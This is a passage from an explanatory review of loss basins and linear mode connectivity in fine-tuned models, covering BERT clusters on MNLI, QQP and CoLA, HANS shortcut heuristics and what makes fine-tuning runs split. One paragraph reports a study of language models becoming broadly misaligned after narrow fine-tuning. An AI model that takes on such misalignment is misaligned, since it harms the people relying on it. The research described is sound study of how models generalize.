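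Much of the theory nevertheless works in the linear setting. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this setting to explain why combining models helps, on the grounds that fine-tuned weights stay close to the pretrained ones. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) says that theory lags well behind practice and points out that one leading analysis applies only to models fine-tuned in linearized form.

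Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, ask how closely fine-tuning follows its linear approximation. They add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the checkpoint (this λ is the strength of the penalty, not a curvature) and prove a limit on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearized counterpart. The proof assumes squared loss and gradient descent, and the limit grows with training time. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, using a method called LoRA that trains only small matrices added to the network. These are some of their results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2):

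| Penalty λ | Distance from start | Output gap to linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |

The strongest penalty kept the model almost nine times closer to the checkpoint than no penalty did, but it reduced the output gap by less than 40%. The gap was larger with a weak penalty than with none. Staying close to the checkpoint therefore helps but does not make fine-tuning linear. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that linear behaviour does not always appear without one.

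Barriers stay low even if the outputs don't follow the extrapolation from the checkpoint, as long as they change almost linearly between the two fine-tuned models. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the change in the network's output scores. So if the scores along the line differ from the weighted average of the two models' scores by at most δ, averaged over the examples, the barrier is at most √2·δ. A barrier of 0.30 therefore means that somewhere on the line the scores differ from that weighted average by at least 0.21, averaged over the examples.

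Zhou and colleagues tested this weaker form of linearity on fine-tuned vision transformers and on T5, a text model. At the layers they examined, the signals in the interpolated network nearly matched the interpolated signals of the two networks in direction and size. They also averaged the weights of many sets of three networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. The accuracy of the averaged network rose and fell with the accuracy from averaging the three networks' outputs. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but the models did not include the text classifiers that Juneja and colleagues found to be separated by barriers. By the bound above, the outputs of networks interpolated between those classifiers cannot be close to linear.

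The linear approximation from the checkpoint can fail while the weaker condition holds. Suppose the output has the same curvature c in all the relevant directions. For a model at distance r from the checkpoint, the approximation is off by ½cr². Halfway between two models at distance D from each other, the output differs from the average of the two models' outputs by ⅛cD². For clipart, r = 157 and D = 178, so the second error is about a third of the first.

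Pretraining might produce this near-linearity because networks become more linear as they train. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the copying experiment in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* while tracking the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In an exactly linear model, the kernel never changes. In ResNet-20, it changed rapidly during the first few passes through the data and then at a slower, steady rate. Copies made after two or three passes ended in the same basin.

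The researchers also trained networks normally at first and then switched to training the linear approximation. This performed as well as full training only when they switched after 15% to 45% of the normal training time, which was later than the point at which the basin was settled. So it can be settled that runs will end up in the same basin before linear training can match full training. These networks also started from random weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pretrained network is still in its slow phase when it starts training on a new task with a new output layer.

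## Do fine-tuned text classifiers split into separate basins?

Some fine-tuned text classifiers do split into separate basins. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned models from one checkpoint and found that, on two of three text tasks, the models formed two groups with loss barriers between them. Models within each group were well connected. On the third task, only one of 48 models was separate from the rest. Later studies have found barriers between fine-tuned BERT models on other tasks, but other kinds of text model have mostly stayed connected.

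### Three tasks and 248 models

Every model began as bert-base-uncased, a standard version of BERT that ignores capitalization, with a new linear output layer on top. The three tasks involve classifying short texts. In MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. QQP contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the model decides whether the questions in each pair are duplicates. In CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not.

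McCoy and colleagues had trained the 100 MNLI models for an earlier study. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 models on QQP and 48 on CoLA. The MNLI and QQP models used the settings that Google recommends for BERT. For QQP, these were three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002. The barriers therefore arose in ordinary fine-tuning.

The CoLA models came from a different training program, which the researchers chose because its default settings gave larger barriers. The program also gave every run the same initial output layer, so these runs differed only in the order of the data.

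### From losses to clusters

A straight line between each pair of the 100 models gives 4,950 lines. The researchers measured the loss at eleven evenly spaced points on each line, including both ends, and calculated the convexity gap from these losses. Each measurement used 512 examples from the task's validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). They put the gaps in a table with one row and one column per model. If all the models shared a basin, every entry would be close to zero. If there were two basins, the gaps would be small between models in the same basin and large between models in different basins.

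To find such groups, they used spectral clustering. This method first turns each gap into a similarity, which is high when the gap is small. It then gives each model i a number xᵢ, choosing the numbers so that similar models get similar ones. Formally, it minimizes

Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all pairs of models,

where Aᵢⱼ is the similarity of models i and j. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares must have a fixed total, because otherwise the method could give every model the same number.

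Suppose models A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Giving A and B the number 1 and C and D the number −1 makes the sum 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6, the lowest possible value. Grouping A with C and B with D instead would give 8.8. The numbers that give the lowest sum therefore show the two groups. With real data, the numbers vary within each group, and the method can give each model several numbers. A simpler clustering method then uses these numbers to divide the models into groups.

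Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the data contain none, so its output alone does not show that there are two basins. The table of gaps is better evidence. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by their score on a diagnostic set and coloured each entry by the size of the gap, blocks of well-connected models were visible. The diagnostic scores were not used to calculate the gaps, so sorting by them could not have produced the blocks.

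### Two groups on MNLI and QQP, one outlier on CoLA

These are the results for the three tasks, with each cluster's average score on the validation set:

| Task | Models | Clusters | Score of larger cluster | Score of smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | two, of 88 and 12 models | 84.4% accuracy | 83.9% accuracy |
| QQP | 100 | two | 0.879 (F1) | 0.872 (F1) |
| CoLA | 48 | one, plus a single outlier | 0.601 (Matthews correlation) | 0.600 (Matthews correlation) |

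F1 and the Matthews correlation are alternatives to accuracy for tasks with unequal class sizes, and both equal 1 for a perfect classifier. On MNLI and QQP, models in the smaller cluster did slightly worse on ordinary data, but the difference was larger than the typical spread within a cluster. On CoLA, the outlier was no worse than the average model.

The split on MNLI also appeared without clustering, in a comparison of the five models that scored best on a diagnostic set with the five that scored worst. Lines between models in the same group met no large barrier, while lines between the two groups tended to cross one. In-between models on a barrier were also less accurate on ordinary MNLI examples, so the barriers do not come only from misplaced confidence.

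The CoLA result shows that data order alone can be enough to put a run in a different basin, since nothing else differed between the runs. But one outlier is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the true rate were one in 48, a new set of 48 runs would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no outlier. Juneja and colleagues attribute the presence or absence of a second CoLA cluster to chance.

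### The loss on planes through three models

A line shows the loss between two models, but a basin has many dimensions. The researchers therefore also mapped the loss on planes. Any three models θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that are not on one line determine a plane, and every point on it has the form

θ₁ + s(θ₂ − θ₁) + t(θ₃ − θ₁).

The three models are the corners of a triangle, and the points inside it are weighted averages of all three. When the triangle included models from both MNLI groups, a large area of high loss filled its centre and extended across the edges joining models from different groups. The rise in loss at the centre was smaller when all three models came from the same group, and smallest for the models that did well on the diagnostic set.

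The planes support the division into two groups, but they also show that neither group fills a perfectly convex basin, so whether a group counts as one ε-convex basin depends on the ε one accepts. The claim that BERT has "two basins" on MNLI is best understood to mean that barriers are much lower within groups than between them.

### Are the basins real?

The clusters also appeared, though less distinctly, when Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis with barrier height and with the area under the loss curve, measured from its lowest point. This suggests they are not just an artefact of the convexity gap, which no earlier work had used. They also appeared when the researchers calculated the convexity gaps from training loss, so they are not specific to the validation examples.

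Distance in weight space separated the models about as well as the convexity gap did, which is a harder problem for the claim that they lie in separate basins. Suppose all the models sit around the foot of one round hill. A straight line between neighbours stays near the foot, while a line between models on opposite sides goes over the top. The convexity gap would then depend only on distance, and two groups on opposite sides of the hill would look like two basins even though they shared one ring-shaped valley.

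To test this, the researchers plotted the gap against the distance for every pair. If the hill were perfectly round, all the pairs would fall on one curve. Instead, the gap rose more slowly with distance for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters. This is evidence against a perfectly round hill, but they found no sharp division between the two kinds of pair. An irregular hill with most models on one side remains possible, and it would also fit the rises in the middle of the single-group triangles.

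Kwok and colleagues also found evidence that distance doesn't fully explain the barriers. Among BERT models fine-tuned on several tasks, the distance between two models had little or no correlation with the barrier between them. Barriers did correlate with differences in the models' internal signals, which suggests that models on opposite sides of a barrier process text differently. However, the two runs in each pair used the same seed and differed only by one small change to the weights, so distance may behave differently between ordinary runs.

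Mismatched neuron order is unlikely to cause the barriers. Juneja and colleagues searched within each attention head (one of the parallel units a transformer uses to relate words to each other) and found nothing to reorder. Kwok and colleagues got the same result for their BERT models. This makes sense because models fine-tuned from identical weights start with their neurons in matching order, and a mismatch would arise only if fine-tuning made neurons exchange roles.

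Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the search cannot rule out every such explanation. Alignment works imperfectly on transformers even when it is clearly needed. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, fine-tuned five BERT models from separate pretraining runs. Reordering their neurons lowered the average barrier on six of eight tasks, but only from 1.31 to 1.11 on CoLA. On MNLI, the barrier rose from 0.61 to 0.72. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that transformers also have symmetries other than neuron order, and that using them can reduce or remove barriers. Such a transformation might connect the BERT clusters, but it would not help anyone who averages the original weights.

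Paths that bend connect the two basins. Juneja and colleagues joined a model from one MNLI group to a model from the other by a path made of straight segments, along which the loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant. Finding this path took about 720 training steps. The basins are therefore separate only in the sense that the loss rises along straight lines between them.

### What this changes for image classifiers

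The text classifiers split into separate basins with standard settings, whereas the CLIP image models had a barrier only at a much higher learning rate. Juneja and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a pretrained model may lead to one of a small set of basins rather than always to the same one. They also suggest that barriers may explain why averaging weights helped text classifiers less than image classifiers in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

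Neyshabur and colleagues could have missed a split like the one on MNLI in their image experiments. With clusters of 88 and 12 models, only 21% of random pairs include one model from each cluster. If all four of their datasets had split in these proportions and they had tested one random pair on each, they would have had a 38% chance of finding no barrier on any dataset.

A good average of many models also doesn't show that they all share a basin. The average of all 100 MNLI models would lie only 12% of the way from the centre of the larger cluster to the centre of the smaller one, so it could still perform well. For the same reason, a few of the 72 CLIP models could have landed in another basin even though their average performs well. The image experiments therefore rule out frequent splits much more firmly than occasional ones, but none of this is evidence that image models do split.

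The choice of measure is less likely to explain the contrast. Most image studies compared error along the line only with error at its two ends, so they could have missed a ridge that lay between two dips and rose no higher than the ends. But Neyshabur and colleagues found that error hardly varied inside the basin they measured on photographs, so any ridge there was probably small.

### Later measurements on text models

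Kwok and colleagues extended the evidence on BERT to five tasks: CoLA, two tasks on whether one text supports another (QNLI and RTE), one on paraphrases (MRPC) and one on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). Larger and earlier changes to one copy's weights led to higher barriers between it and the other copy, and BERT was more sensitive to the size of the change than their ResNet image models were. This confirms that fine-tuned BERT models can have barriers between them, but it doesn't show that they fall into a few distinct groups, because the experiment compared pairs of copies and not a large collection of runs.

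On the path between Verma and Elbayad's BERT models, the loss on several tasks fell below that of both end models about 15% of the way from each end, then rose in the middle. Barrier height understates a ridge of this shape, which is why the convexity gap is useful for text. However, these models started from different checkpoints, so their barriers (an average of 1.37 on QQP, for example) are not estimates of the barrier between two fine-tuning runs that differ only in seed.

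The main contrary evidence comes from *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of T5 on MNLI and on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task. Pairs of models stayed connected when they differed in data order or in the random noise added to their starting weights. Even models trained on separate halves of MNLI were connected. The researchers checked 24 points along each line, so they are unlikely to have missed a broad barrier.

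But Qin and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times and reported the average. If T5 split as BERT did on MNLI, there would be about a 50% chance that none of three random pairs included models from both clusters. The results therefore show that barriers are not typical for T5, but they don't rule out a small second cluster. Qin and colleagues did find a clear drop in performance between some models trained with adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen network. The drop appeared when the adapters started from different random values, and a curved path again avoided it.

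Accuracy stayed nearly flat along the line between fine-tuned copies of a more recent encoder. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned a model built on ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, to choose between written options. Two seeds of the basic version each scored 92.6% on 743 questions, and the lowest score between them was 91.9%. For two seeds of another version, the dip was 0.1 points, within the margin of error. Khan and colleagues call the first dip a barrier because its estimated range, 0.1 to 1.5 points, excludes zero. But the dip amounts to about five questions and is well below the two-point threshold that Frankle and colleagues used. It also occurs a tenth of the way along the line, whereas one would expect a ridge between two basins to be in the middle. All the runs started with the same trained output layers, which removes one source of variation that the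 BERT models on MNLI and QQP had.

Models that generate text have also stayed connected in recent tests. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports no barrier between two seeds of a LoRA fine-tune for reasoning, with a rise of only 0.004 at the midpoint. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models, each trained in two ways to answer in French, German or Spanish. Every point on the line between the two versions kept at least 86% of the gain from training. However, the test measured how reliably the models used the target language, and a model can do that even where its loss is higher.

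## Do models in separate basins generalize by different rules?

On MNLI, the two groups of BERT models seem to follow different rules on sentences unlike their training data, though neither group follows the right ones. The evidence from other tasks is weaker.

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the 100 MNLI models that Juneja and colleagues later sorted into basins. They found that the models performed very similarly on ordinary data. Accuracy on 9,815 validation examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 models were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

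The same models, which differed only in their seeds, varied widely on a diagnostic set called HANS. Accuracy on its most variable part ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, it ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss landscape has many local minima that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. They did not examine the landscape itself, but Juneja and colleagues later did.

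### The three shortcuts in HANS

A model can do well on MNLI with shortcuts, because few of the training examples contradict them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS to detect three such heuristics:

| Heuristic | The second sentence follows if... | Example where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all its words appear in the first | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
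| Subsequence | it is an unbroken run of words from the first | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | it is a complete grammatical unit of the first, such as a clause | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it in the table. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of these, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks. A model can classify those 133 correctly with another shortcut, by treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

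HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, with 1,000 examples per template. The heuristic gives the right answer for five templates and the wrong answer for the other five. The only possible answers are "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing would score 50%. A model that strictly applied a heuristic would score 100% on the examples that support it and 0% on those that contradict it. The HANS scores below are for the contradicting examples unless stated otherwise. On these, the 100 BERT models averaged 28% for lexical overlap, 5% for subsequence and 13% for constituent.

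### How the MNLI basins differ

Juneja and colleagues compared the HANS scores of their two clusters of MNLI models. Of the 100 models, the 12 in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on lexical overlap, and none scored above about 16%. Models in the larger cluster averaged 30.1%.

A model could raise its score by answering "does not follow" more often, without understanding the sentences any better. The examples that support the heuristic help to rule this out, because all 100 models correctly answered "follows" for 93% to 98% of them. Models in the smaller cluster also answered "follows" for about 90% of the pairs where that was wrong, so they barely distinguished the two kinds of pair. Models in the larger cluster did so for about 70%, so they must have used word order or grammar at least some of the time.

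By contrast, models that avoided the constituent heuristic tended to be in the smaller cluster. To apply this heuristic, a model must recognise which words form a clause, so Juneja and colleagues treat reliance on it as a sign of sensitivity to grammar. On their account, models in the larger basin use sentence structure, including through this faulty heuristic, while models in the smaller basin treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

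Models in both basins make errors. The larger cluster averaged 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. All 100 models failed on passive sentences. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", they nearly always accepted "The senators helped the managers", and none scored above 4% on such pairs.

The "unordered words" description is also only approximate. A model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would score 0% on the constituent examples too, because their second sentences also reuse words from the first, so it could not do better on them than other models. HANS also tests both halves of conditional sentences. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" implies neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. A model that ignored word order would have no way to distinguish the clause that "if" belongs to from the other one. Yet in the results of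 McCoy and colleagues, every model scored at least 14% on clauses introduced by words like "if" and at most 3% on the other clause. So even the models in the smaller cluster apparently used word order to some extent.

The clusters' sizes, means and spreads imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap scores. Most of the rest is variation within the larger cluster, where the standard deviation is 11 percentage points. A model's position relative to the centres of both clusters predicts the scores better. Even in the weaker version of the analysis, with 256 examples per line, the correlation is −0.65, which corresponds to 42% of the variance. Models near the boundary of the larger cluster behaved a little more like those in the smaller one, so behaviour changes gradually between the clusters.

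Juneja and colleagues also considered whether the clusters differ in awareness of word position rather than grammar. They rejected this because cluster membership predicted subsequence scores poorly. But those scores ranged only from 1% to 14% across all 100 models, which leaves little variation to predict.

### Weaker results on QQP and CoLA

The diagnostic set for the QQP models, which judge whether two questions are duplicates, was PAWS-QQP, from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). It contains pairs of questions with the same or nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" A program swapped words or phrases of the same type, such as two adjectives or two place names, and kept the new question if a language model rated it nearly as natural as the original. People then corrected or rejected faulty questions, and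 five raters judged whether each pair had the same meaning.

Ordinary QQP data does little to train a model to use word order. About 1,000 of its pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of these are duplicates. BERT models trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on PAWS-QQP. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised this to 85%, so BERT can learn to use word order when trained on examples where it matters.

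The two QQP clusters hardly differed on this test, with an average F1 of 0.436 for the larger and 0.424 for the smaller. Both scores are below the roughly 0.48 that a model would get by always answering "duplicate", given that 31.3% of pairs in PAWS-QQP as a whole are duplicates. It is therefore hard to say that either cluster has learned to use word order. Scores on ordinary QQP data separated the clusters far more clearly, and Juneja and colleagues accept that the heuristic tested by PAWS-QQP may not be the real difference between them.

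The CoLA models classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English. CoLA's out-of-distribution examples come from different linguistics papers than its training examples, so a model must recognise kinds of error that the training papers may not cover. On the out-of-distribution examples, the 47 models in the main cluster had an average Matthews correlation of 0.537. The one model outside it scored 0.576, higher than any other. It would have had a one-in-48 chance of ranking first even if its position in weight space were unrelated to its score. The result is suggestive, but one model cannot show that its basin generally holds better ones. It does show that a model outside the main basin need not generalize worse, although the smaller clusters on the other two tasks might suggest that it would.

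### Could something else explain the link?

Models in the smaller MNLI cluster might just be worse overall, with low HANS scores as one symptom. Scores on MNLI and on lexical overlap are positively correlated, so this is plausible. The table gives the cluster averages, and measures the differences in standard deviations (SDs) of the larger cluster's scores:

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Difference in averages | Larger cluster's average minus best score in smaller cluster |
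|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.5 SDs | 1.0 SD |
| HANS lexical overlap | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.9 SDs | 1.3 SDs |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.0 SDs | 5.0 SDs |
| PAWS-QQP | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.4 SDs | 0.6 SDs |
| CoLA, in-distribution | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 SDs | 0.06 SDs |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.6 SDs | −2.6 SDs |

Juneja and colleagues rely on the last column. The best model in the smaller MNLI cluster was 1.3 SDs below the larger cluster's average on lexical overlap, but only 1.0 SD below it on MNLI. This suggests that the clusters are more distinct on HANS than on MNLI. But the difference in averages suggests the opposite, so these numbers are inconclusive.

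The constituent heuristic provides better evidence. Models that avoided it tended to do worse on MNLI and on most of the diagnostic sets, whereas a difference in overall quality should move all the scores in the same direction. The CoLA results also count against overall quality as the explanation, because the outlier was average on ordinary data and exceptional on the other data. (The paper's text gives the outlier's in-distribution difference as 0.6 SDs, but its table gives 0.06, which is what the averages imply.) On QQP, overall quality is still the better explanation.

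The comparison with ordinary accuracy is also weaker because the researchers measured both the convexity gaps and the in-distribution scores on the same validation set, as the test labels are not public. Quirks of those examples could make the clusters match ordinary accuracy more closely than they would on separate examples. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the clusters reflect overall quality than for their link with HANS, which played no part in the clustering. Clusters based on training loss also predicted lexical overlap scores. Measuring the gaps on half of the validation set and accuracy on the other half would test how closely the clusters track ordinary accuracy.

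Another possible explanation is sharpness. Some researchers argue that models generalize worse when the loss rises steeply around them, although this is controversial. Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as

100 × (L_max − L) / (1 + L),

where L is the model's loss and L_max is the highest loss they could find by changing each weight w by at most 0.00001 × (|w| + 1). This predicted lexical overlap scores much less well than a model's position relative to the clusters did. They tested only one measure of sharpness at one scale, so other versions of the idea remain possible.

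Distance is harder to rule out, because plain distance in weight space also predicted lexical overlap scores well. Juneja and colleagues suggest that basins may force the two groups apart, and that the resulting distance determines which rule a model follows. Alternatively, models close together in weight space may behave alike whether or not a barrier separates them from other models. In that case, the clusters would still predict behaviour, but the barriers would be incidental. Separating these explanations would require pairs of models that are equally far apart, some with a barrier between them and some without.

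RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. When fine-tuned on MNLI, RoBERTa models had barriers between them of similar height to those between BERT models, but they formed no clear clusters. So a barrier of a given height does not always separate two distinct groups of models.

### What lies between the basins

Juneja and colleagues measured loss along straight lines between the five best and the five worst models on lexical overlap. MNLI loss rose in the middle, but lexical overlap loss on HANS had no matching peak. One might expect such a peak if barriers separate different rules.

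Along the path between two of the worst models, loss on the lexical overlap examples fell well below its value at either end. Their basin therefore contains models with lower loss on HANS than the ones training produced. Between two of the best models, the loss improved only slightly. However, some of the models along these paths may only have been less confident in their wrong answers.

The low-loss curved path between the basins showed the reverse pattern. Lexical overlap loss rose to a peak along it, so models partway along the path did worse on HANS. This is understandable because the researchers trained the path to keep the loss low on MNLI, not on HANS. The peak also means that many settings of the weights fit MNLI while relying heavily on the shortcut. Juneja and colleagues remark that gradient descent finds better models despite the many poor ones.

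Curved low-loss paths do not always pass through worse models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* fitted a path between two language models, one trained with AdamW and the other with Muon, on one text dataset and tested it on a separate set of stories. Loss on the stories was lower along the path than the weighted average of the losses at its two ends. However, predicting unfamiliar text is a much broader test than HANS, and a model's average loss can improve while it still relies on a particular shortcut.

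### Do barriers predict behaviour in later experiments?

There appears to be no direct replication. A replication would require fine-tuning many new models, grouping them by the barriers between them, and comparing them on a diagnostic set.

In the closest follow-up, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the original 100 MNLI models on lexical overlap. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, without any adjustment or further training, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy. Joining models from different groups also reduced it only slightly if the switch came early, but accuracy fell significantly when the first model supplied more than three-quarters of the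 layers.

This suggests that the two groups process sentences in compatible ways until the last few layers. It also confirms that ordinary MNLI data can be used to detect a difference in how models treat HANS. But Brown and colleagues selected the models by their HANS scores, so the experiment cannot show whether basins predict those scores. They also left out the 80 models in the middle, which made the contrast sharper than it would be in the whole set.

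In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10 images by adding a small box whose position gave away the right class. They trained networks on these images until the networks relied on the box, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a high learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the weights before and after fine-tuning, and the network no longer relied on the box. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no barrier, and the network still used the box when it was present.

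Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models rely on different features of the input whenever a loss barrier remains between them after accounting for neuron order and similar symmetries. They show that the conjecture holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. Their fine-tuning experiments are consistent with it, but they compare a fine-tuned network with the pretrained network it started from, not with another fine-tuned network. The high learning rate in these experiments could also have caused both the barrier and the change in behaviour.

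They also tried to change the behaviour by creating a barrier. Their method fine-tunes a network on clean pictures while raising the loss at random points on the line between its current and starting weights. In one experiment, where 60% of the original training pictures had a box, accuracy on pictures with randomly placed boxes was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate and 73.4% after the new method. However, the method also trains the network to represent pictures with and without boxes in the same way. That alone discourages use of the box, so the improvement does not show what the barrier contributed.

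Even if the conjecture is true, models without a barrier between them need not follow the same rule. Lubana and colleagues point out that in a purely linear model, any two solutions are connected, whatever features they use. Lion and colleagues (2024), cited by Kwok and colleagues, found that models within one basin can be as diverse as models from several.

Other evidence suggests that models in one basin are usually more alike. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of image networks from the same random weights on different data. Pairs in the same basin tended to share more mistakes than pairs in different basins. But these networks had no pretraining. Smaller learning rates also made pairs both better connected and more similar, so the barrier itself may not explain the difference.

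Recent tests on fine-tuned language models show that a behaviour can survive along the line between two models' weights when both models have it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports results for 18 models, each trained with different seeds to adopt habits such as answering in bullet points. Across 369 lines and ten such habits, the weakest point on the line kept a median of 100% of the gain from training. For five behaviours that involved following a rule, such as a cipher, the median was 98%. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, two runs with different seeds were trained on questions with randomised names, and accuracy on a name-swapping test stayed between 82.3% and 86.0% along the line between them. In both studies, the two ends had learned the same behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about whether a barrier would separate models that had learned different behaviours.

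It is also unclear how often the fine-tuning seed changes the rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For one such task, they varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different local minimum. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The search covered only one task, but its result contrasts with MNLI, where changing the seed was enough to produce very different behaviour.

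Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, directly compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, then tested it on questions that mixed the two regions. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and models that failed on them often did as well as the others on the kind of question used in fine-tuning.

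To isolate the effect of the fine-tuning seed, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The seed made little difference when a checkpoint led to clearly good or bad results. Only borderline checkpoints gave widely varying results. Yang and Park compared accuracies here, not loss barriers, and the task is artificial. But if language models behave similarly, BERT may split on MNLI because its checkpoint is borderline, so that fine-tuning can lead about equally well to either way of generalizing.

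## What decides whether fine-tuning runs stay together or split?

Several factors affect whether fine-tuning runs stay in the same basin. Barriers between runs are higher when the runs diverge early in fine-tuning, and a high learning rate combined with long training can move a network out of its basin. In BERT, training the new output layer first almost eliminated the separate clusters. The pretrained checkpoint also matters, but more pretraining does not always lower the barriers, and for some language models it raised them. Most of these factors have been tested in only one or two experiments, and only the work on BERT looked for distinct groups of models as well as barriers between pairs.

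### Timing and size of the disturbance

Two runs with different seeds differ at every step, so comparing them at the end does not show when they parted. Kwok and colleagues removed every difference but one, in five steps:

1. Choose a starting network, with either random or pretrained weights.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Copy it, and add a small change to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same examples in the same order, with the same image distortions and exactly repeatable arithmetic.
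5. Measure the barrier in training loss between the two final networks.

The researchers confirmed that without the change in step 3, the copies finish identical, so any difference at the end comes from that change. They varied its timing and its size, measured as a share of the size of a freshly initialized network's weights. The change was made either in a random direction or in the direction of one extra training step on a random batch.

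Networks trained from scratch were extremely sensitive to small changes at first. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% or a change to a single weight at the start of training led to a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of 10% produced any barrier.

Pretraining made image networks much more robust. When Kwok and colleagues transferred ResNet-50 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barriers stayed near zero for changes of up to 1%, even at the first step of fine-tuning. At these sizes, a checkpoint from 30% of the way through pretraining did as well as the final one, but a checkpoint from 0.24% of the way through gave barriers more like those of training from scratch. Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was also more stable than the reverse, so stability depends on the tasks as well as the amount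 of pretraining.

A simple calculation suggests how a tiny change could grow. Let d be a small difference between the two copies' weights, in a direction where the loss has curvature h. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns it into

(1 − ηh)·d.

If h is negative, the factor is above 1 and the difference grows. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.5, it grows by 5% per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. The difference also grows if ηh is above 2, because each step then overshoots.

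Real training did not follow this formula for long. Kwok and colleagues found that neither distance nor barrier height grew exponentially. Under the formula, a change 1,000 times as large would leave the copies 1,000 times as far apart. When ResNet-50 transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a change of 0.001% at the first step left the copies 39.4 apart, and a change of 1% left them 40.4 apart. The final distance therefore depended on the later training and hardly at all on the size of the initial change.

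### More pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on five text tasks, starting from MultiBERT checkpoints saved at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. They found that stability did not consistently improve with more pretraining. On QNLI and RTE, runs from the final checkpoint had the highest barriers of the three.

The researchers suspect that the final checkpoint had fitted its pretraining data too closely and become brittle. They note that it was less accurate on these tasks before fine-tuning, with 44% on QNLI against 54% for the earliest checkpoint. This is weak evidence, because BERT has no trained output layer for the task yet, and guessing would give about 50%. Although its fine-tuning was less stable, the final checkpoint was the most accurate afterwards, with 91% on QNLI against 84% for the earliest.

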